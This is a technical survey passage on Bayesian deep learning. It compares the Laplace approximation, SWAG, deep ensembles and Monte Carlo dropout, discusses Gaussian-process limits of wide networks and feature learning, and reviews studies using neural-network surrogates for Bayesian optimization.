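### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation also works on a trained network. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so training with it leads to weights $w^*$ at or near a peak of the posterior. The method measures how sharply the posterior falls away from that peak. It computes the matrix $H$ of second derivatives at $w^*$ of the energy $U(w)$, the same function that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses, and takes

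$$q(w)=\mathcal N(w^*,\,H^{-1}).$$

If a small change to a weight makes the fit much worse, the curvature is high and the variance is small. In the one-weight network $y=wx$, the curvature after $n$ measurements at $x=1$ is $1+n$. The variance is therefore $1/(1+n)$, which is exact because the posterior is Gaussian.

For a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Wang and Yeung (2016), in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, dismissed the method as unrealistic for this reason. Later versions keep only part of the matrix, such as its diagonal, a compressed block for each layer, or the block for the last layer. According to Papamarkou and colleagues, the method now adds no time to training and afterwards takes about as long as a few more passes through the data.

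A Gaussian can be a poor match for the true posterior even near the peak. Consider the network $f(x)=vwx$, with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight and 100 measurements at $x=1$ that average 1.01, each with a noise variance of 1. The posterior has a peak at $v=w=1$. The data determine the product $vw$ to within about 0.1, but many pairs of weights have a product close to 1, and they lie along a curve. The Laplace Gaussian is long and straight, so many of its samples leave the curve. Predictions from the Gaussian's samples have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which is far too large. The usual remedy, linearization, replaces the network with its linear approximation around $w^*$ when making predictions. Here it gives a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

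A more fundamental flaw of the Laplace approximation, according to Papamarkou and colleagues, is that its result depends on how the weights are parameterized. Suppose the exact posterior of a positive weight $w$ is proportional to $w^2e^{-w}$, which has a median of 2.67. A Laplace approximation for $w$ has a median of 2 and gives an 8% probability to negative values, which are impossible. A Laplace approximation for $\log w$ allows no negative values of $w$ and puts its median at 3.

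Gaussian variational inference has a theoretical advantage over the Laplace approximation. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2024 seminar at which the statistician Pierre Alquier discussed theoretical guarantees called PAC-Bayes bounds. Whenever such a bound proves that the Laplace approximation converges to the right answer as data accumulate, it proves the same for the Gaussian variational approximation. The reverse is not true, and Alquier gave an example in which only the variational method converges. He added that such properties are only one consideration in choosing a method.

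### A Gaussian from the end of training

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, avoids second derivatives altogether. Maddox and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Gradient descent on small random batches of data never quite settles, because each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, and SWAG uses this wandering to estimate the width of the posterior:

1. Train the network, then continue with a fairly large step size.
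2. Save the weights at regular intervals, such as after each pass through the data.
3. Compute the average $\bar w$ of the saved weights and the variance of each weight. Also keep the most recent deviations from the average, which record how weights moved together.
4. Draw weights from a Gaussian that combines the two records, and average the predictions.

The implied posterior is

$$q(w)=\mathcal N\!\left(\bar w,\ \tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right),$$

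where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the separate variances and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ is the covariance of the recent deviations. Like the Laplace approximation, it describes the surroundings of a single solution.

The width depends on the training settings as well as the data. Suppose the one-weight network has measurements of 0, 0, 2 and 2 at $x=1$, and each training step uses one of them, chosen at random, to stand for all four. With a step size of 0.1, the weight varies around its best value of 0.8 with a variance of 0.21, close to the exact 0.20. With the same data and a step size of 0.01, the variance is only 0.016. The user therefore has to choose the step size separately, for example by testing on held-out examples.

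### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble needs no new mathematics. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed it in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. One trains $M$ copies of the network on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order, then averages their predictions. The implied distribution is a set of equal point masses at the trained weights $w_1^*,\dots,w_M^*$:

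$$q(w)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta_{w_m^*}.$$

Unlike the other three methods, an ensemble requires training several networks, and its members can reach quite different solutions. But if the loss has only one minimum, they all reach the same solution. For example, an ensemble of one-weight networks trained on four measurements has an epistemic variance of zero, although the correct value at $x=1$ is 0.2.

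Anchored ensembles, which Pearce and colleagues introduced in 2020, address this problem. Each member is pulled towards its own set of weights drawn from the prior, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls every member towards zero. Where the data don't determine a weight, its values across the members stay as spread out as they are under the prior.

The table shows how much the implied posteriors differ in the earlier two-weight example, where nine measurements at (1, 1) determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The dropout row assumes $p=0.5$, no weight decay and measurements that average 1. The SWAG row assumes a step size at which the sum of the weights fluctuates with the correct variance.

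| Method | Epistemic variance at (1, 1), as in the data | Epistemic variance at (1, −1), never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Laplace, full matrix | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Laplace, diagonal only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| SWAG | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | 0 | 2.00 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.006 | 2.00 |
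| Anchored ensemble, with noise added to each member's data | 0.11 | 2.00 |

Without weight decay, the ensemble gets the untested input right only because its starting weights happen to have the same distribution as the prior. Training never changes the difference between the weights, so each member keeps its initial difference. SWAG does badly at (1, −1) because the batches move the weights only along the direction that the data determine. The example is unfair to ensembles in one respect, because a linear model has a single mode and the main argument for ensembles is that they find several.

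### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov argue that an ensemble of separately trained networks is at least approximately Bayesian. In their view, averaging over plausible weights defines the Bayesian approach. With the usual priors, most of the posterior's probability lies near weights that fit the data well, so the trained members can serve as rough samples from it. Since a sample from a new mode adds more than another sample from the same mode, five separately trained networks may approximate the average better than many draws from a Gaussian around one solution. They also proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member of an ensemble.

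The main objection is that an ensemble does not converge to the posterior as it grows. It weights modes by how often training reaches them instead of by their probability, and it ignores the width of each mode. If training a one-weight network always led to the same weight, an ensemble of a million such networks would still have zero variance. For these reasons, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, describes them as not Bayesian in the classical sense.

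Wild and colleagues (2023) made the difference precise by writing both methods as ways to minimize one quantity over all distributions $q$:

$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb E_q\big[-\log p(D\mid w)\big]+\lambda\,D(q,p).$$

The second term measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda=1$, the minimum is the exact posterior, as in variational inference. If $\lambda=0$, nothing keeps the distribution spread out, and each member moves downhill independently, which is how an ensemble trains. Wild and colleagues concluded that an ensemble becomes Bayesian only with an extra term that keeps its members diverse. For example, adding suitable random noise to each step would give the one-weight networks the correct variance of 0.2. Yet according to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, ensembles with such guarantees have not beaten ordinary ones in practice,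 perhaps because large networks have so many modes that a handful of members cannot come close to covering them.

Wild and colleagues fixed the prior in advance. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues instead defend ensembles using empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior from the data by maximizing the marginal likelihood, just as Gaussian process users choose lengthscales. If any prior is allowed, the best choice puts all its probability on the weights that fit the data best. Suppose three settings of the weights tie for the best fit and each has a prior probability of one third. Bayes' rule multiplies all three by the same likelihood, so each posterior probability is also one third, and an ensemble of those three settings is an exact Bayesian average.

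The proof is correct, but it applies equally to a prior that puts all its probability on one of the best settings, whose exact posterior is a single network with no epistemic uncertainty. The marginal likelihood is the same for that network as for an ensemble of three, so it can't be used to choose between them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally good by this measure, and that such priors may be too strong because the posterior is the same as the prior. They suggest that choosing a more diverse prior might improve the uncertainty estimates.

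Averaging an ensemble's predictions can also be justified without a prior. The negative log-likelihood of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean negative log-likelihood of the members. For example, if two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. This guarantee holds for any set of networks. It supports averaging for prediction, but it does not imply that the spread of the members measures how much the data leave undetermined.

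### Objections to dropout

The Bayesian reading of dropout has a weaker basis. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout's predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose 100 hidden units each pass on the input $x$, and the output is a weighted sum of them. With a dropout probability of $p=0.5$, no weight decay, and measurements at $x=1$ that average 1, training sets every outgoing weight to 2/101. The predictions at $x=1$ then have a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.0098. This variance doesn't depend on the number of measurements, although the exact epistemic variance would approach zero as they accumulate.

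Tuning $p$ on held-out data or learning it during training partly answers this objection, since a rate that falls as data arrive makes the variance fall too. But a single rate for a whole layer cannot give the sum of two weights a low variance and their difference a high one, which is why the dropout row of the table has the same variance for both inputs.

A more technical objection to the derivation is that the ELBO includes the divergence of $q$ from the prior, which is infinite when $q$ has point masses and the prior is a smooth Gaussian. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by replacing each point mass with a very narrow Gaussian. As these Gaussians become narrower, the bound falls without limit, although its gradient with respect to the trained weights still makes sense. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani criticized dropout's approximate posterior on these grounds in 2018. Training with dropout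 may still work well, but the value of the bound doesn't measure how close $q$ is to the posterior.

### The programme's critics and its authors' second thoughts

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that every Bayesian posterior is merely a weighted ensemble of models. In classical statistics, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that, as data accumulate, Bayesian intervals contain the true parameters as often as they should under any reasonable prior. The theorem requires far more data than parameters. Large networks usually have more parameters than data, so the prior matters a great deal, and nobody has clear guidance on how to choose it.

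For Melev and Kauermann, a 95% interval from a network's posterior therefore means only that 95% of the weighted models predict a value inside it, which doesn't establish whether the true value lies there. They propose judging a prior by coverage, which is how often the nominal 95% intervals contain the outcome over many training sets and new cases. They also propose correcting the intervals with held-out data. Asking for good coverage is sensible, and it applies equally to all four approximations. But good coverage on familiar inputs, like good calibration, does not guarantee reliable intervals on unfamiliar ones.

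The programme's supporters have also become more self-critical. Thirteen of the position paper's 25 authors attended the November 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In its report, Fortuin and colleagues write that the methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". They partly blame inflated expectations, which lead researchers to overlook simpler tools such as conformal prediction. Conformal prediction gives an interval or a set of labels for each prediction and guarantees how often the interval or set contains the true value, provided that the order of the data carries no information. Participants agreed that other methods can sometimes supply uncertainty estimates too. A more distinctive benefit, they thought, was that Bayesian methods can update a model with new data without retraining it from scratch.

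Participants in the seminar disagreed about Bayesian methods for large language models. Laurence Aitchison, who co-wrote the position paper, argued that a Bayesian treatment adds nothing to the first stage of training if the model sees each piece of text only once, because overfitting is not a concern in that case. He thought it was more useful in fine-tuning, where a model adapts to a small data set. Speakers also debated whether Bayes' theorem is "broken" for predictions with large models, but reached no consensus. Some argued that beliefs about individual weights make no sense, while others blamed the approximations rather than the theorem.

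The authors have not settled on one direction since then. David Rügamer, another of the 25, joined Sommer in arguing in 2026 that sampling from the posterior is now practical, which would reduce the need for some of the approximations that need less computation. Three others helped organize a further workshop on the role of Bayesian methods, announced for October 2026 in Edinburgh (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, *Workshop on Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism*, 2026).

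### A network joined to a graphical model

Wang and Yeung use the name "Bayesian deep learning" differently, for combining deep networks with probabilistic graphical models. A graphical model is a set of random variables with a diagram showing which ones depend directly on which others. In their view, deep networks are good at perception, such as reading text or recognizing objects, while graphical models are better at reasoning about relations. They give the example of a doctor, who must see the spot on a scan and work out which disease would explain all the symptoms. A suspected disease can in turn help the doctor decide whether the spot is a tumour.

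A model of this type has a perception component, a probabilistic deep network, and a task-specific component, a graphical model. Hinge variables connect the two. Training both components together lets information flow between them in both directions.

One of their examples, collaborative deep learning, recommends scientific articles. An autoencoder reads the words of article $j$ and compresses them into a code $c_j$. The rest of the model is

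$$v_j=c_j+\epsilon_j,\qquad R_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(u_i^\top v_j,\ C_{ij}^{-1}).$$

The vector $u_i$ describes the tastes of user $i$, and $R_{ij}$ is 1 if that user has saved article $j$. The confidence $C_{ij}$ is usually higher for saved articles, since the user may never have seen the others. The hinge variable $v_j$ describes article $j$ based on its text, and the offset $\epsilon_j$ adjusts this description to reflect what readers like.

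Suppose an article has the code (1, 0) and a user has the tastes (0.5, 1). With no readers yet, the offset is zero and the predicted rating is 0.5. If other readers' choices later move the offset to (0.2, 0.5), the prediction rises to 1.1. Those choices also help train the autoencoder to extract features of the text that predict what people read.

Wang and Yeung stress the uncertainty in passing information between the components, which here is the variance of $\epsilon_j$. A variance of zero would force every article's description to match its text exactly. They report that the recommender did significantly better with a positive variance, chosen by hand. However, the main version of the model has no posterior over its weights. To save computation, it finds the single most probable value of every unknown and predicts from those values. Wang and Yeung also describe a version that uses sampling.

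Under this meaning, Bayesian deep learning is a plan for combining models, including those from the other families, rather than an alternative to them. Wang and Yeung reserve the term "Bayesian neural network" for a network with a distribution over its weights, which could serve as the perception component. Ecosyste.ms' *Bayesian Deep Learning*, a copy of their survey's continually updated reading list, includes many variational autoencoders and lists Bayesian neural networks as building blocks. Dropout, ensembles, SWAG and the Laplace approximation would be ways to fit such networks, but none would count as Bayesian deep learning by itself.

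The five criteria would also give different results. A graphical model's variables have stated roles, such as a user's tastes, so it would be more interpretable than an ordinary network with dropout. Its treatment of epistemic uncertainty could range from a full posterior to none, because the name describes how the parts fit together, not the method of inference.

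## Nonlinear mapping and learned features

A predictor has to represent the relation between inputs and outputs, and it has to work with features in which that relation is simple. A method may do only one of these well. For example, a Gaussian process (GP) with a squared-exponential kernel can fit almost any smooth curve, but it compares photographs pixel by pixel. Shifting a picture of a cat slightly to the left changes many pixels, so the kernel may treat the two pictures as nearly unrelated. A convolutional network can learn features that hardly change under the shift.

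### Why universal approximation settles little

A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. Weighted sums of squared-exponential kernels, and of many other kernels, can do the same. This property, called universal approximation, guarantees that a good fit exists, but not that a realistic number of examples is enough to find it. A lookup table also has this property if its intervals keep getting finer, but dividing the range of each of ten inputs into only ten intervals already gives ten billion cells to fill.

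Statisticians therefore ask how fast the error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. The minimax rate is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for every function in a given class. For functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) gives the minimax rate for the squared error as

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

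When $\beta=1$, which roughly means that the function has a limited slope, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data with one input and 4,096 times as much with ten. Neither a kernel nor a network can improve on this rate for every such function.

Faster learning requires the function to have some structure. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) studies compositional functions, which apply one simple function after another. A standard example is the generalized additive model:

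$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=h\big(g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_d(x_d)\big).$$

A medical risk score can have this form. Age, blood pressure and weight each contribute points, and a curve $h$ converts the total into a risk. Each unknown function has a single input, so the best possible error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of risk factors.

### Functions that Gaussian processes learn slowly

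Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, proved that GPs cannot reach this rate when there are three or more inputs. In their setting, the inputs cover the unit cube evenly and each measurement has Gaussian noise of variance 1. The true function is a generalized additive model in which $h$ and every $g_i$ have values and slopes between −1 and 1. The prior is a GP with mean zero and any kernel at all, and the kernel may even change with the number of measurements. For the hardest function in the class, the error falls no faster than

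$$n^{-\frac{2+d}{4+4d}}.$$

They also derived a slower rate, $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, for GPs built from wavelets, which are short, localized waves. The table shows the factor by which a large data set must grow to halve the error at each rate.

| Number of inputs | Best possible method | Any GP, at best | GP built from wavelets, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9.2 | 32 |
| 10 | 8 | 12.7 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 8 | 15.6 | 5 × 10³⁰ |

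The wavelet rate equals the minimax rate for arbitrary functions with limited slopes, so a wavelet GP gains nothing from the additive structure. Giordano and colleagues left open whether every GP performs this badly, but they expect that at least a tighter general bound is possible.

The proof divides the cube into many small cells and takes the true function to be zero except for a narrow bump in one cell. Each such bump is a generalized additive model, because $|x_1-a_1|+\dots+|x_d-a_d|$ measures the distance from the cell's centre $a$, and $h$ can map small distances to positive values and all others to zero. To learn such functions quickly, a method must find the right cell and ignore the noise in the rest.

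A GP cannot do this well, because its posterior mean is a linear function of the measurements. It multiplies each measured coefficient by a factor that depends on the kernel and on $n$ but not on the measured values. Suppose there are 100 cells, the bump has a coefficient of 10, and every coefficient has noise of variance 1. Nobody knows beforehand which cell has the bump, so the best choice is to multiply every coefficient by one half. The expected squared error is then 50, with 25 from shrinking the bump and 25 from noise in the 100 coefficients. A nonlinear rule that keeps only coefficients with absolute value above 4 has an expected squared error of about 1.1. Changing the kernel doesn't help, since a kernel that favours some cells does worse when the bump is elsewhere.

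The slow rate also affects the error bars. If the posterior's spread is as large as the error, the intervals are much wider than the data justify. If the spread is smaller, the intervals miss the true function. Giordano and colleagues add that this problem applies to the function as a whole, but a GP may still give good error bars for a single quantity such as an average.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the error of the posterior mean only for $n\ge 2(d+2)!$, which is 240 measurements for three inputs but about 958 million for ten. It is therefore of little use to a laboratory with a hundred experiments. The proof also assumes that the kernel is chosen before the outputs arrive, but most users fit lengthscales to the outputs, which makes the prediction a nonlinear function of the measurements. Neal (1998), in *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors*, points out that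 a prior over the kernel's settings lets a GP discover which inputs are relevant. This is a modest form of feature learning, because the GP can learn to ignore an irrelevant blood test but can't build a new feature from the pixels of a scan. The theorem also does not cover GPs that work on features from a network, or deep GPs, which feed one GP into another.

Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) have matching positive results. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) proves that their posteriors approach compositional functions at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for a broad range of priors. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) adds that a BNN in which most weights are zero can do this without being given the function's structure, because it learns from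 the data how many steps the function has, which variables enter each step and how smooth the steps are. Both theorems apply to the exact posterior of a network whose size grows with the data. Practitioners have only approximations to it, and a poor approximation could lose the advantage.

### Very wide networks become Gaussian processes

The contrast between the two families is less sharp than these theorems suggest, because a BNN turns into a GP as its layers get wider. Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s. Consider a network with $H$ hidden units and activation function $\phi$:

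$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,\phi(w_j^\top x+c_j).$$

Give the output weights $v_j$ independent priors with mean zero and variance $\sigma_v^2/H$, and give every unit the same prior for its incoming weights. For a fixed input, $f(x)$ is then a sum of many small, independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same argument applies jointly to the values at any finite set of inputs, which is the definition of a GP. If the bias $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$, the kernel is

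$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(w^\top x+c)\,\phi(w^\top x'+c)\big].$$

The argument requires weights with finite variance (*Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2023). In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived the kernel for two types of hidden unit and noted that, paradoxically, an infinite network can be easier to compute with than a finite one.

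Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to many layers, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) did so independently. Once the units of one layer behave like draws from a GP, the next layer again adds up many independent terms. Each layer's kernel therefore follows from the one before:

$$K^{l}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E_{(u,u')\sim\mathcal N(0,K^{l-1})}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big].$$

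For ReLU units without biases, two inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0. The recursion raises it to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Depth changes which inputs count as similar, but the formula doesn't use the labels, so two pictures have the same similarity whether the task is to recognize animals or to estimate the time of day.

### Why the features stop adapting

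Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, explains the loss by treating the hidden layer as a kernel. If one fixes a network's incoming weights, the output is a GP whose kernel is an average over the hidden units:

$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\phi(w_j^\top x)\,\phi(w_j^\top x').$$

In a narrow network the kernel $\hat k$, an average over the $H$ hidden units, varies a lot from one draw of the weights to another, so the posterior can put more probability on draws whose kernel suits the data. In a wide network every draw gives nearly the same kernel. For a linear network and an input at which each $w_j^\top x$ has variance 1, the prior standard deviation of $\hat k(x,x)$ is $\sqrt{2/H}$, which is 0.71 with 4 units, 0.045 with 1,000 and 0.0014 with a million. At infinite width the kernel is fixed, so the data cannot change it. Pretraining on a large collection of images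 would also be pointless, because it would leave the features unchanged.

In his 1998 *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, David MacKay noted that researchers had promoted neural networks as models that discover features, while GPs merely smooth the data. If GPs could replace networks, he asked, had people oversold networks or underestimated smoothing? Neal had already noticed that, with Gaussian priors, each unit in a very wide network contributes almost nothing and so cannot represent a feature by itself. He suggested priors with heavier tails, which let a few units keep large output weights. Such networks converge to a different kind of random function, called a stable process.

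In early experiments on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that fully connected networks became more accurate as they got wider and closer to the GP, and that the GP usually did better than the finite networks. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) confirmed the GP's advantage for fully connected networks in a larger study, but found that finite convolutional networks beat their kernel counterparts. Whether fixed features reduce accuracy therefore depends on the architecture. Aitchison offers a partial explanation. Because a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image, its kernel averages over fewer independent random numbers and can adapt more.

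Aitchison also showed the effect in a simple case, using data generated by linear networks with 1, 2 or 4 hidden units. There were 20 four-dimensional inputs, each with ten outputs. The marginal likelihood was highest for models of the same width as the network that generated the data, and it fell for wider ones. An intermediate width also did best when the true network received distorted inputs, such as inputs multiplied by 100, so that none of the candidate models was right. All these networks compute linear functions, but the narrow ones do better because they can learn a few features that the ten outputs share.

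Aitchison compared a trained 34-layer image classifier with its infinite-width counterpart. The correlation between their kernels fell from about 0.5 in the first layers to close to zero in the last. The trained network's kernel instead resembled the labels, with high similarity between pictures of the same class. This is good evidence that training reshapes features, but the classifier was trained by ordinary gradient descent, so the result doesn't establish that a Bayesian posterior would do the same.

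Aitchison's analysis of deep linear networks suggests that an exact posterior might not learn features when the network is wide. In the single most probable set of weights, the features adapt to the labels at any width, but in samples from the posterior, adaptation depends on the ratio of the width to the number of outputs. When the two are equal, the similarities between features move steadily from those of the inputs towards those of the labels. When the network is much wider, they remain as they were under the prior. Dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation start from ordinary training, so they keep learned features at widths where an exact posterior might lose them.

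### Ways to keep feature learning at large width

Theorists have since looked for limits that keep the convenient mathematics but still let networks learn features. One solution is to make most layers infinitely wide but keep narrow layers, or bottlenecks, between them. The kernel after a bottleneck depends on a small number of random values, so the data can still shape it. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) confirms that networks learn hidden features in such limits, and Aitchison shows that these networks are a form of deep GP. The ratio in the linear theory suggests another solution, which is to increase the number of outputs along with the width.

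A third approach scales the starting weights and step sizes differently. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed that one such scaling lets features keep changing during gradient descent even at infinite width. In the simplest version, the output weights are typically of size $1/H$ instead of $1/\sqrt H$, so the hidden units must change together to produce an output of normal size.

Applying this to Bayesian inference makes the prior variance of the output proportional to $1/H$, so the data can have a substantial effect on the posterior only if the noise variance also shrinks as the width $H$ grows. For example, with 1,000 units, a prior variance of 1/1,000, a noise variance of 1 and one measurement of 1, the posterior mean is only about 0.001. Shrinking the noise variance gives each measurement more weight, much as a cold posterior does.

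Another approach is to keep the network at finite width and calculate how far it departs from its infinite-width limit. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) does this because infinitely wide networks are essentially linear models on random features. It expands the network's behaviour in powers of one over the width. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites work by Yaida in which such corrections improved Bayesian inference. Together these results partly answer MacKay's question. The loss of features results from a particular way of making networks wide, and GPs aren't the only possible limit.

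### What a variational autoencoder's code leaves out

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns features for reconstructing its input, using an encoder and decoder that are as nonlinear as any other neural network. To predict a label, a second model must be trained on the encoder's output, and it can use only the information that output retains.

Suppose each image has two independent properties, brightness with a variance of 9 and shape with a variance of 1, and the label depends only on shape. A VAE with a linear decoder, a decoder noise variance of 0.5 and a one-number code will encode brightness, because doing so reduces the reconstruction error most. A classifier that sees only the code can do no better than guess. With a two-number code, the VAE captures shape as well. But in a real image, the detail that matters may be a tumour a few pixels wide, and dozens of irrelevant properties may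 vary more. A VAE trained on unlabelled scans can still help when labels are scarce, if the main differences between scans are relevant to the diagnosis.

Posterior collapse can also leave the code empty, so that the encoder returns the prior for every input. The linear model from the earlier section shows how this happens. There, $x=2z+\text{noise}$ with a noise variance of 1, and the inputs have a variance of 5. For a given noise variance $s$, the best slope $a$ satisfies

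$$a^2=\max(5-s,\,0).$$

A noise variance of 3 reduces the slope from 2 to 1.41. At a variance of 5 or more, the best slope is zero and the code carries no information. For the same reason, the VAE in the brightness example would not encode shape if the decoder's noise variance were 1 or more.

Learning the noise variance from the data does not solve the problem in this model. A slope of 2 with a noise variance of 1 and a slope of 0 with a noise variance of 5 both imply that inputs have mean 0 and variance 5. With a perfect encoder, both models have an ELBO of −2.62 at $x=3$, so training does not favor the slope of 2, which makes the code informative. An imperfect encoder makes training favor the slope of 0, which leaves the code unused. For example, if the encoder's distribution is too narrow, the ELBO of the slope-2 model drops to −3.87, while that of the slope-0 model stays at −2.62 because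 its encoder only needs to return the prior.

The same thing can happen with a powerful decoder. A decoder that predicts each word of a sentence from the preceding words may model text well without a code, in which case using the code only adds a divergence penalty. To avoid this, practitioners often reduce the weight of the penalty early in training or choose a less flexible decoder. They can detect collapse by checking the average divergence from the prior, which is close to zero for every unused dimension. A high likelihood on new inputs does not rule out collapse.

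### Tests on expensive optimization problems

Bayesian optimization is a practical way to compare GPs and BNNs because it uses the surrogate model's predictions and error bars to choose the next experiment. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compares GPs, several kinds of BNN, deep ensembles and infinite-width BNNs on problems with different numbers of inputs and objectives. The ranking of the methods varied greatly from problem to problem. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the best way to fit a finite BNN, deep ensembles did relatively poorly, and infinite-width BNNs looked especially promising on problems with many inputs.

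Two later studies built on this work and reached different conclusions about problems with around a thousand inputs. Fotias and Gaganis (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage*, simulated an underground reservoir where some wells inject carbon dioxide and others pump out brine to relieve the pressure. They compared eight surrogates: a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, BNNs fitted by variational inference and by two versions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an infinite-width BNN, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and a GP on features from a network. The finite BNNs had three hidden layers of 100 units.

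On a small problem with 16 adjustable quantities and 75 simulations per surrogate, every method found a schedule that stored about 2.3 trillion cubic feet of gas, compared with 1.9 trillion for the original schedule. Dropout and the ensemble ranked second and third on this problem but last on a variant with a second objective and one more adjustable quantity, where variational inference ranked first. Fotias and Gaganis do not report repeated runs for this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

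The large problem had 961 adjustable quantities and four objectives. Each surrogate ran eight times, with 120 rounds of five simulations. Fotias and Gaganis expected BNNs to win, but the GP had the highest average hypervolume, a measure of how good a set of trade-offs between the objectives a search has found. Its lead did not come from outstanding results on single objectives:

| Best value found, average of eight runs | GP | Range of the other seven |
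|---|---|---|
| Ratio of trapped to mobile gas | 0.527 | 0.576–0.592 |
| Gas stored, trillion cubic feet | 1.761 | 1.755–1.758 |
| Steadiness of injection (maximum 1) | 0.626 | 0.752–1.000 |
| Net present value, billion euros | 1.359 | 1.354–1.358 |

The GP was clearly behind on two objectives and only slightly ahead on the other two, so its advantage probably came from better compromises between them. The problem may also hide differences between surrogates, because the scheduled brine rates often have no effect and so give a surrogate little to learn from. If a schedule calls for more brine than a well can deliver, the simulator cuts the rate to what is feasible, and many different schedules then have the same result.

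Hirt, Suwanto and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning*, got the opposite result for GPs. Their task was to tune a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller plans ahead by minimizing a cost function, part of which is a small neural network, and the search adjusts that network's weights. Networks of three sizes gave 66, 546 and 1,116 parameters to tune. Hirt and colleagues compared random search with three surrogates and ran each combination 21 times:

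| Parameters to tune | GP with a Matérn kernel | Finite-width BNN | Infinite-width BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | Clearly better than random search | Clearly better than random search | Slightly ahead of the other two |
| 546 | Barely better than random search | Better than the Matérn GP | Best |
| 1,116 | No better than random search | Not run, because sampling took too much computation | Best |

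They conclude that BNN surrogates scale better than GPs to many parameters. The data reasonably support this for the finite BNN at 546 parameters. However, the infinite-width BNN performed best overall, and it is itself a GP, as Hirt and colleagues state. Its kernel comes from a network's architecture, but its features cannot adapt, so its success is evidence for a better kernel and not for learned features. In the carbon-storage study, the infinite-width BNN performed worse than the squared-exponential GP on the large problem. Each study therefore includes a comparison between two GPs, with opposite results.

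The scale of the kernel may explain much of the disagreement. Two random points in a unit cube are about $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart, or 13.6 for 1,116 inputs. With a lengthscale of 1, the Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ gives them a correlation of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The GP's uncertainty is then almost the same at nearly every untested point, and its search is close to random. Multiplying the lengthscale by $\sqrt d$ raises the correlation to 0.88. The infinite-width kernel has a similar correction built in, because its first layer divides the dot product of the two points by $d$. Without biases, that layer's correlation between two random points is about 0.75, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand.

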